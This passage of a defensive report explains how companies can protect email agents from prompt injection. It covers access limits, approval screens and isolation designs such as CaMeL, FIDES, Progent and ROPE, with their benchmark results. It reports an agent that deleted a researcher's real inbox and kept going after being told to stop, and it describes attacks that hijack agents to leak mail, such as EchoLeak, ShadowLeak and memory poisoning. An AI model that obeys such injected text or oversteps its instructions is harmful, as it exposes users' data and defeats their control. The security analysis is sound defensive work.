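OpenAI describes issuing access in two stages. When the purchasing manager asks for a summary of supplier mail, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is running and what the task allows. The agent's software then exchanges this for a short-lived token limited to one service and one kind of action, such as reading the supplier folder. If the manager later wants a reply sent, the software has to request another token. The software also keeps all tokens out of the prompt so that the model can't reveal them.

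Short token lifetimes help against stolen tokens and forgotten agents. They do much less against an injected instruction that arrives mid-task, when the token is valid and the agent is supposed to be reading mail. The EchoLeak attack needed only one answer from the assistant to leak data. A company that buys a ready-made assistant may have no control over how long the assistant's tokens last, so it should ask the vendor before signing.

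### Separating reading from sending

The agencies suggest giving agents distinct roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In the manager's case, one agent would read and summarise the mail but could not send anything. Another would send replies but see only the manager's instruction and the text the manager chose to include. The split is weaker if the reader's output passes straight to the sender, because a summary can contain an injected instruction. Designs that track where data came from address this problem.

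The company also has to limit who the sending agent can contact. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the mail server should block messages to unapproved recipients, even if the agent's software allows them. Other features need the same limit, because an agent that can't email outsiders may still be able to invite them to a meeting, with text in the description, or share a file with them and trigger a notification.

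Customers can't set some of these limits themselves. The ShadowLeak attack sent Gmail data out through OpenAI's servers, so the victim company's firewall had no effect, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* explained. The provider has to restrict web requests from its servers. A customer can ask what restrictions exist and, if the product allows it, avoid giving the same agent both web browsing and mailbox access.

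The entries on a list of permitted destinations also need checking. EchoLeak got past such a list because one approved service could forward data elsewhere. Listing exact addresses is safer than listing domains, and services that forward requests shouldn't be included.

### Keeping memory apart

An agent's memory can carry an attack from one task into the next. The United Nations University (UNU) describes research in which a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions. Copilot wrote the attacker's instructions into its memory, which persists across sessions. A running prompt could reach every account the user had linked to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar, and the researchers extracted whole emails, some with passwords in plain text.

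A company can reduce this risk by keeping a separate memory for each user and purpose, setting entries to expire, and preventing the agent from saving anything while outside content is in its prompt. The last measure makes the agent less convenient to use. For example, if a manager mentions preferring amounts in euros just after the agent has read a supplier's email, the agent couldn't save that preference, and the manager would have to enter it in a settings page.

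### A fresh check at each action

An agent's permissions can become outdated while it is running. The agencies therefore recommend checking identity and permission again at every request, through one central service that applies the company's policy. An employee who changes departments should then lose access to the old team's files immediately, even if an agent is already working on them.

Weng and colleagues propose a stricter check. A staff member signs a series of instructions in advance, and a controller outside the model releases them one at a time. The controller blocks any tool call that doesn't match the current instruction, including calls that are altered or out of order. In their tests, this brought attack success close to zero while ordinary tasks remained workable. Someone must know the steps beforehand, so the design would suit a monthly invoice run much better than a request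 to "deal with my inbox". Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their tools freely.

Telling an agent to be careful does not replace limits on what it can reach and do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when told to stop.

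### A worked example

Suppose the purchasing manager has six years of mail, about 60,000 messages, and can open 120,000 files. The mailbox agent inherits access to all of it. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how much each limit contributes.

| Limit added | Messages the agent can read | Files it can read | Addresses it can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 120,000 | Any |
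| Overshared files corrected | 60,000 | 30,000 | Any |
| Supplier mail folder and purchasing library only | 12,000 | 4,000 | Any |
| Last 30 days only | 160 | 200 | Any |
| No files labelled confidential | 160 | 150 | Any |
| Approved recipients only | 160 | 150 | 60 supplier contacts |

With these limits, the agent can reach one message in 375 and one file in 800. The date limit is the easiest to set and removes nearly 99% of the messages left after the folder limit. The label limit removes only 50 files, though they may be the 50 that matter most, and it depends on staff labelling files correctly.

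Counting messages and files gives only a rough idea of the harm. A hostile email that arrived yesterday is among the 160, and it can still make the agent report a false price or leave out a complaint. The recipient list doesn't stop every leak either. If an attacker has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox, the agent could send them competitors' quotes from the other messages without breaking any rule in the table.

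The company could narrow the task further by letting the agent read only messages from the supplier it is answering. With 40 suppliers writing equally often, that would be about four messages, and a leak would mostly return the supplier's own words. But the agent could no longer compare prices, which may be the reason the manager wanted it. The harms that remain possible after this choice are the agent's effective blast radius, and the agent's owner should know what they are.

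### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for combinations of access. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

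An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, either by human approval or by some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", but [C] also covers changes such as deleting files.

Meta illustrates the rule with an "Email-Bot" that has all three properties because it reads incoming mail [A], searches the existing inbox [B] and sends replies [C]. Meta suggests three ways to bring it within the rule. To remove [A], the bot could process mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. That won't work for a purchasing manager, whose suppliers are outsiders, and a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text or lose control of an account. To remove [B], the bot could run in a test environment, but then it would have no real mailbox. The remaining option is to restrict [C], so that the bot sends only to trusted recipients or only after a person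 has checked the draft.

A useful mail agent, then, usually needs a recipient list or human approval to satisfy the rule. The rule shows where a company needs a control, but the protection depends on how good that control is. An agent restricted to a recipient list, for example, can still leak a competitor's quotes. Meta supports the rule with reasoning and examples but no measurements. It acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in an answer, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

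The rule applies to a session, meaning work done with one continuous prompt, so it can miss risks that pass between sessions. A company could have one session read outside mail and another, with a fresh prompt, send replies. Each would have only two properties if the first couldn't send and the second read nothing untrusted. But if the second session loads notes that the first one saved, it is reading untrusted content. A company should therefore treat anything an agent writes after reading outside mail as untrusted too.

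### Which actions need approval, and who decides

The agencies recommend rating each action by its likely impact and how easily someone could reverse it, and requiring approval where a mistake would do serious harm. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. OpenAI's examples include sending funds, changing records and contacting customers. For a mail agent, the list of actions that need approval should cover messages to outsiders, changes to who can open a file, permanent deletion and any new commitment on the company's behalf. A new forwarding rule calls for more caution than any single message, because it keeps sending mail out after the agent has stopped.

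The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. An injected instruction that can make an agent send a file could also make it treat the file as too trivial to need approval.

Leaving the decision to each employee also has problems. Yan compared three arrangements with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action individually and let through about 40% of the overreaching actions. Another group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. About 60% of the overreaching actions went through in that group. In the third group, a model reviewed each action, and the share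 that went through was between the other two.

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under their rules. The three arrangements differed in several ways, and Yan didn't isolate why this group approved more than the first. Still, the result is evidence against relying only on employees' own settings. An administrator could set "never" for the few actions that no task requires, such as creating an external forwarding rule, though Yan didn't test rules set centrally.

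### What the approver must see

An approval request often shows only the next step, and a harmful action can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report. It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

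Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and one sentence on what the whole chain of steps would do. The approver can open the recorded events behind that sentence. These records come from a monitor outside the model, so a manipulated agent can't supply a reassuring account of its own work. The researchers compared this screen with three simpler ones by having 80 volunteers each decide on 12 requests. Half of the requests were unsafe.

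| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

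Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts better may have helped further, but the range of plausible values includes no difference. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem depended on a link running through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the last two screens.

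For a company choosing a product, the practical minimum is an approval request that shows the proposed effect, the affected data and the destination, as OpenAI recommends. "Allow Outlook to send?" alone isn't enough. The service should also request approval again if the recipient or attachment changes after approval.

### Habitual approval

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop reading them. The largest measurement comes from Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17%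 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This 13.6% refusal rate is much lower than the one Hossain and colleagues found, where volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest description. One likely reason is that half of the requests in their study were unsafe, which gave people cause for suspicion, while Anthropic's testers met one bad request among many good ones. An employee approving a mail agent's actions is closer to the testers' situation, because attacks are rare. But the employee might do better than 13.6%, because an email address is easier to read than a shell command, and because the employee is protecting a real mailbox while the testers weren't working on their own projects.

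Evidence from other coding work supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust, but the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like reduced effort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files partly to user review. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

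Asking users for approval less often, and about more important things, may help. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows the purpose as well as the step, though users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A mail agent could therefore ask the manager to approve a batch of supplier replies, with the recipients and attachments listed together, and ask separately about anything unusual.

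A company can also have software do the routine checking. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells the product and its customers want fewer interruptions. Its earlier engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, often because the reviewer took an earlier remark by the user as consent. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review with it where the stakes are high. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor as an automatic block, and for one agent it cut the unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. For mail, it seems sensible to let software stop the obvious violations and have a person review the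 few actions that could cause serious harm.

### Why approving a send comes too late for the read

Refusing an agent's request to send a message does not delete existing copies of the material in the message. The agent has usually read that material before a manager sees the request, so it is already in the prompt and has passed through the provider's servers. It may also be in the agent's memory or in a log that other staff can open.

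After an approver refuses a message, the agent can still try a route that doesn't require approval, such as a web search or a calendar invitation. An approver who notices something wrong should therefore refuse the message and end the session, so that the agent doesn't continue with an attacker's instructions and confidential data in the same prompt.

Approval can control what an agent reads only if it comes before the agent opens the document. If the supplier agent tries to open a contract outside its folder, the software can pause and ask the manager to grant access to that document for that task only. This adds approval requests, so it works only if the agent's ordinary access already covers most of what its work requires.

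### A path between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research published the details of the flaw through which Gmail data could pass between ChatGPT accounts. The case shows that there are limits to what a customer's own restrictions can prevent. For some tasks, ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed environment that belongs to one session. The containers couldn't connect directly to the internet or to one another, but they could all download software packages from an internal store and attach labels to its files. A container working for one account could write a label that a container working for another account could read.

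The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), this could happen when the victim pasted in a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation or used a custom version of ChatGPT that contained the instruction. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched the attacker's command from the labels, read the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results where the attacker's session could collect them. The answer carried a small notice, "Talked to Gmail", but as Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) pointed out, it appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, too late for the victim to stop it.

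OpenAI had not applied least privilege to its own containers. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the containers' credentials were meant for fetching packages but could also change labels, which let the containers leave messages for one another. Read-only credentials would have prevented this. OpenAI has since shut down the package store. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described another hidden route out of the same kind of environment. OpenAI had closed that route in February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

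Customers could not have closed the path between accounts. The traffic never passed through their firewalls, and a list of approved email recipients would not have helped because ChatGPT sent no email. Customers could limit how much was exposed, since the attack could reach only the services connected to the victim's session. eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. This might have interrupted the theft when ChatGPT opened Gmail, if the user had wondered why an unrelated question required reading mail, but a user who had already approved many such requests that day would probably have approved this one too.

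## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions to act

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but an outsider's email can still influence what the agent does within those limits. Several research groups have designed agents in which ordinary software prevents this by applying fixed rules outside the model, so a more persuasive email doesn't change the software's decision.

The designs differ in how they handle a request such as the purchasing manager asking the agent to "send Alice the agenda in Bob's last email". Alice is a colleague, and Bob works for a supplier. Bob's email contains the agenda and a line, which Bob may not have written, telling the reader to send the agenda to an outside address instead. An ordinary agent reads the whole email before it fills in the recipient, so the line could change where the agenda goes.

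### Fixing the plan before reading

The agent can plan the whole job from the manager's request: find Bob's latest email, extract the agenda, look up Alice's address and send the agenda there. If the agent commits to these steps before opening the email, the injected line cannot add or change a step.

A simpler version fixes only the list of tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "tool filter", in which the model picks the tools a task needs before it sees any outside content and the software removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise mail would keep its reading tool and lose its sending tool. The filter does not protect the manager's request, because sending the agenda to Alice takes the same tool as sending it to an outsider. In 17% of the paper's test cases, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. An injected instruction could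 also tell the agent to wait until a later task in the same session provides the right tool.

### A second model that reads but cannot act

Some model still has to find the agenda in Bob's email. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The planning model has the tools but never sees the email, and the reading model sees the email but has no tools. The software stores the text the reading model extracts under a name such as "agenda", and the planning model refers to the text by that name without seeing it.

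The injected line therefore reaches only the reading model, which can't send anything. The separation is weaker when the recipient must also come from the email. If the manager had asked the agent to send the agenda to "the person Bob mentions", the reading model would extract an address from the email, and the planning model would use that address without seeing it.

### Tracking data through a program

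CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, adds a check for such cases. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, having seen very little progress towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years. As TechSpot explains, the planning model writes its plan as a short program in a cut-down version of Python. A secure interpreter runs the program and traces the origin of each piece of data.

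For the manager's request, the program would fetch Bob's email, get the agenda from the reading model, look up Alice and send the message. Before sending, the interpreter checks where the recipient and the content came from. Alice's address came from the company directory, so it passes. An address taken from Bob's email would stay labeled with that origin through every later step, and the interpreter could block the message or prompt the manager to confirm it.

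### Labels that follow each value

FIDES, a Microsoft design, makes these checks with two labels on every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the software combines two values, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

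readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

FIDES also uses a separate reading model and keeps untrusted text in named variables. The labels for the manager's request could look like this:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to send a message | Manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Alice's address | Company directory | Trusted | All staff |
| Agenda | Bob's email, through the reading model | Untrusted | Manager and Bob |
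| Outside address | Bob's email | Untrusted | Manager and Bob |

For a tool that sends messages, the rule can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body. This rule allows the message to Alice but blocks a message to the outside address, because that address came from Bob's email. If the planning model opens the email itself, everything it decides afterwards becomes untrusted, so the rule blocks even the message to Alice.

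A second rule allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. Applied strictly, this rule would also block the manager's request, because Alice wasn't on Bob's email. Costa and colleagues note that a company can rely on the first rule alone and treat a trusted request to share something as intentional. This is convenient, but it removes a safeguard against a manager forwarding confidential material by mistake.

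FIDES can also pass limited information from an email to the planning model. It can restrict the reading model to a yes or no answer, for example on whether the email asks for a meeting. An attacker may still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction.

### Rules written for each task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the planning model may read the whole of Bob's email, but software checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside content. For the manager's request, the rules might allow a search for Bob's mail, a directory lookup and a message to Alice's address. If the injected line leads the agent to try to message the outsider, the software refuses the call because no rule allows it, and returns an error. The agent can then continue with the original task.

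The rules can change as the agent learns more. For each proposed change, a solver (a program that works out logical consequences) checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect automatically. In Shi and colleagues' main tests, 6% of the changes needed approval.

The order of the agent's steps can matter. In one of the researchers' examples, the rules let the agent send a Slack message to anyone until it looks up a person's name, and then only to that person. If the manager's agent worked this way and opened Bob's email before finding Alice's address, the rules would allow it to send a message to the outsider.

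### A false agenda sent to the right person

All these designs can deliver a falsified agenda to Alice. The injected line could make the reading model leave out an item or change the meeting time, and the message would still go to a trusted recipient. Alice would have little reason to doubt it, because it would come from the manager's real address. FIDES could require the message body to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't forward anything from Bob's email. Having software copy Bob's text unchanged would prevent the reading model from altering it, but wouldn't help if the attacker had written the agenda.

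Information can also leak without the agent copying it into a message. If an agent opens a certain web page only when a contract is worth more than a million euros, the page's owner can learn from a visit that the contract exceeds that amount. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for FIDES covers direct copying but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind against their own system.

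### AgentDojo and the early results

Most published results for these designs come from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates travel booking, banking, the chat service Slack, and a workspace with email, a calendar and a cloud drive. An agent receives a user's task and reads simulated data containing an attacker's instructions. The workspace has 40 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a security code to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal gives 240 attack cases, and the four settings together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later version with over 900.

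After each AgentDojo run, software checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. AgentDojo does not use a model as the judge because an injected instruction might fool that model too. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal succeeded.

With no added defence, an agent using GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, carried out the attacker's goal in up to 47.7% of pairs. The tool filter reduced the rate to 7.5%. Costa and colleagues later used the same model to test each part of FIDES separately. The table shows the share of workspace tasks completed when there was no attack. It also shows the number of successful attacks across all four settings, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

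| Agent | Workspace tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0% | 0 |
| Untrusted text kept in variables and never read | 47.5% | 0 |
| Variables and a reading model, without label rules | 63.5% | 21 |
| Full FIDES | 59.0% | 0 |

The setup in the third row comes closest to fixing the plan before reading. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed over a third fewer tasks. Adding a reading model recovered many of those tasks but let some attacks through, because the planning model could still open the untrusted text. The label rules stopped these attacks with only a small further drop in completed workspace tasks. The drop was larger in other areas, such as banking, where full FIDES completed 52.5% of tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, handled the variables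 better and completed more tasks.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attacks succeeded among those it was designed to stop. These figures come from Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the original paper. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In that test, they automatically approved every loosening of the rules to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

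### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo's tasks suit these designs unusually well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They built a harder test with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, covering shopping, software projects and daily life, with email among the tools. Every task requires replanning and includes a legitimate instruction in outside content, such as a request to log in before paying, so the defence can't simply ignore all instructions found there.

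An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded in 37.8% of cases. The tool filter cut attack success to 4.2%, but the agent completed only 8.3% of tasks. Progent cut attack success to 1.7%, with 6.7% of tasks completed. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks, so the perfect security score is worth little here. Li and colleagues had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which excludes help a real employee might give. Even so, the results show that AgentDojo greatly overstated how much useful work the defended agents could do.

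### Attackers who adapt

The 2024 and 2025 tests mainly used attacks that the researchers had chosen before they built the defence. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues of the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an attack designed for it. They targeted the language model that updates Progent's rules. They injected text that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step the user had already authorised, hoping the model would add a rule to allow it.

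The test was run three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings. Progent reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, at 2.6%. But the adapted attack's milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low figure doesn't show how Progent would handle a better attack. The test also provides almost no evidence about mail. In the workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, because the small model ignored the injected instructions and carried on with the user's task.

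With Progent, task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% in this test, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the drop in completion may have occurred because Narisetty and colleagues also used the small model to write the rules, whereas Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) soon reported a worse result from a stronger adaptive test, which used a program that repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction in response to the running defence. On AgentDyn, the attack succeeded more than 12% of the time against Progent with two of the models tested. Rules enforced outside the model still help, but an adaptive attacker can exploit a language model that helps write them.

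### ROPE: checking where a value came from

Ma and colleagues designed ROPE to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. The agent may read outside content and change its plan freely. Before it sends a message, pays someone or changes a file, software checks that each sensitive value, such as a recipient or an account number, comes from an acceptable source. Depending on the task, an acceptable source can be the user's request, an authenticated source that the user named, or the user's own protected records.

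A separate model, the router, sees only trusted information and chooses the rule for each value. For the manager's request, it should require Alice's address as the recipient, and the software would then reject the outsider's. A poorly chosen rule could undo this protection. If the rule let any source the manager named supply the recipient, the software would accept an outside address in Bob's authenticated email, because the manager named Bob.

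On AgentDyn, an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded in 49.6% of cases. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks and attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases. With Progent, it completed 6.7% of tasks. Across four models, ROPE kept attack success between 0.2% and 0.3%, and the program that rewrites injected instructions barely raised it. Attacks spread over several steps never succeeded against ROPE on the three models tested, but 71.0% of them succeeded against one undefended model.

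These are the best combined results for security and completed work among the designs here, but three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so an independent test would be valuable. ROPE's AgentDojo tests also left out the mail and calendar setting, although AgentDyn does include email tasks. All four models are well behind the current ones, which may complete more tasks and resist more attacks without help.

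Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the standard tests. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, so there was no action for ROPE to check. Another 21 put harmful content into a message to an approved recipient, which is the same problem as the false agenda. In one of these, the agent sent a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had asked the agent to take a sensitive value from content that an attacker could write.

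### What a company gives up

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes designs that make agents more secure by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. A mailbox agent built this way mainly loses tasks whose next step depends on what a message says. It can still carry out "Send Alice the agenda", which specifies the action and recipient in advance, but not "Do whatever John's email asks", because the software can't determine which of John's instructions the manager would want followed.

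ROPE blocked one legitimate task, in which a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it using the payment instructions in it. The account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE had no way to distinguish the real number from one an attacker had inserted. A company could avoid this by keeping approved account numbers in a protected supplier record. A genuine change of bank details would then need a separate check.

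How much these designs limit an agent depends on its tasks. Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks required the agent to choose its next action from what it read, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks. These designs therefore suit forwarding agendas and preparing summaries much better than handling a shared inbox where each message may require a different action. A company could use an isolated agent for the routine work and leave the rest to an employee, or to an agent that needs approval for each action.

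Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. FIDES needs a label for every source of data, and ROPE needs a list of every tool that can change something and every value that could cause harm. Authenticated sender addresses help with labelling, but they don't authenticate forwarded text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a simple scheme that labels data only as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. This is easier to maintain than a list of readers for every document, but it can't represent a rule that Bob's agenda may go to Alice but not to the rest of the company.

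Using a model to write the rules saves work, but the model can make mistakes. ROPE's main results used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. With cheaper routers, attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Ma and colleagues brought it back to zero by preventing the router from loosening any default rule, but the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks, about half as many as with the stronger router. Defenses can also raise running costs. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

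### Use in commercial products

It is unclear whether any major commercial mail assistant uses one of these designs. Microsoft researchers developed FIDES and published a tutorial for it, but their paper doesn't describe its use in Copilot. Narisetty and colleagues mention a "deployed form" of FIDES that treats unlabelled data as trusted, but they don't name a product. They report that LaunchSafe is building its own agent-security tools on rules enforced outside the model. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the agent product OpenHands, but these research tests don't show that the suppliers adopted Progent.

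A company that builds its own agent can try the published code for FIDES, Progent or ROPE. A company that buys one can ask the vendor which component chooses the recipient of a message, whether that component has already read outside content, and what software checks the choice. The vendor should be able to demonstrate this with a request like the manager's and show the rule that stops the message to the outsider.

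## Filtering text before the agent reads it

Isolation designs let hostile text reach the agent but limit what that text can influence, whereas filters remove or flag it before the model reads it. Filters are the easiest protection to add because they need no change to the agent or its model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend them but say they only "partially mitigate" common risks. Filters fall short mainly because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary mail that even a low false-alarm rate can flag many harmless messages for each attack, and because attackers can reword whatever a filter catches.

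### What a filter does to an email

Software can clean a supplier's email before the purchasing manager's agent reads it. It deletes text hidden from human readers, removes comments and scripts, and turns links and external pictures into plain text so that they don't load. Deleting hidden text matters more than simplifying the layout. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, simplifying the layout made smaller models easier to steer. Cleaning does not remove instructions written in ordinary visible sentences.

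The application can then mark the email by putting delimiters around it and telling the model that everything between them is data. The best-known version is called spotlighting. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the manager's request after the email so that the model reads the request last. Neither method helps if the model still follows instructions in the email.

A classifier is a separate model that scores how closely a text resembles an injection, usually from 0 to 1. Software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5, and flags anything above it. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that filters built on large language models capture meaning well but require another model call, so some researchers use smaller and faster models.

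The software can replace a flagged item, quarantine it, or let it through with a warning. *RAISED* (2026) shows the bluntest option, in which a short notice replaces the entire tool result and the agent never sees the original. If the filter was wrong, the supplier's email is missing from the manager's summary. Quarantine holds the item until a person reviews it. A warning lets the agent continue and tells the user that something looked suspicious. This is convenient, but it protects the user only if the warning arrives in time.

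Some filters try to remove injected instructions while keeping the data the agent needs. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a filter that has the model state in advance what data it expects from a tool and in what format, such as one email address. The filter then passes on only the data that fits, so a paragraph of instructions in a contact's "comments" field never reaches the agent. This doesn't work when the agent needs a whole email body. For those cases, a second filter shows the text to a model and, if the text triggers a tool call, removes the words responsible. Together, the two filters kept attack success below 1% on AgentDojo, but only against three stock attacks.

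*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) waits until the agent proposes an action, then reruns that step with a cleaned version of the outside content. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the original content probably caused the proposal, and the agent continues from the cleaned version. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests, and the system raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. Each check needs several extra model runs.

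### Where each check belongs

A filter acts on an outsider's email before the agent reads it. People often confuse it with other safeguards between the email and the agent's actions. Training a model to ignore embedded instructions changes the model and leaves the email unchanged. An output check examines what the model produces after reading the email.

| Point in the pipeline | What the check does there | What it can miss |
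|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway (the server that receives outside mail) | Cleans and scores each message on arrival | Shared files, chats and anything else that doesn't arrive by mail |
| Document index | Cleans and scores files, including comments and properties | Changes made after the scan, unless it runs again |
| Tool result, just before the model reads it | Marks and scores whatever the agent has fetched | Instructions that read like ordinary business text |
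| The model | Has learned in training to ignore embedded instructions | Attacks unlike those in its training |
| Tool call or answer, before it takes effect | Checks recipients, links and known secrets | Harm that needs no forbidden link or recipient, such as a false summary |

The tool-result check covers the most sources, but in a ready-made assistant the vendor usually controls it. The customer may control only the gateway.

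One strong result supports output checks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets placed in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary application code checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Protecting a mail system would be harder, because the code in the test only had to protect a few known secrets and nobody can list every confidential sentence in a mailbox.

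### When almost everything is harmless

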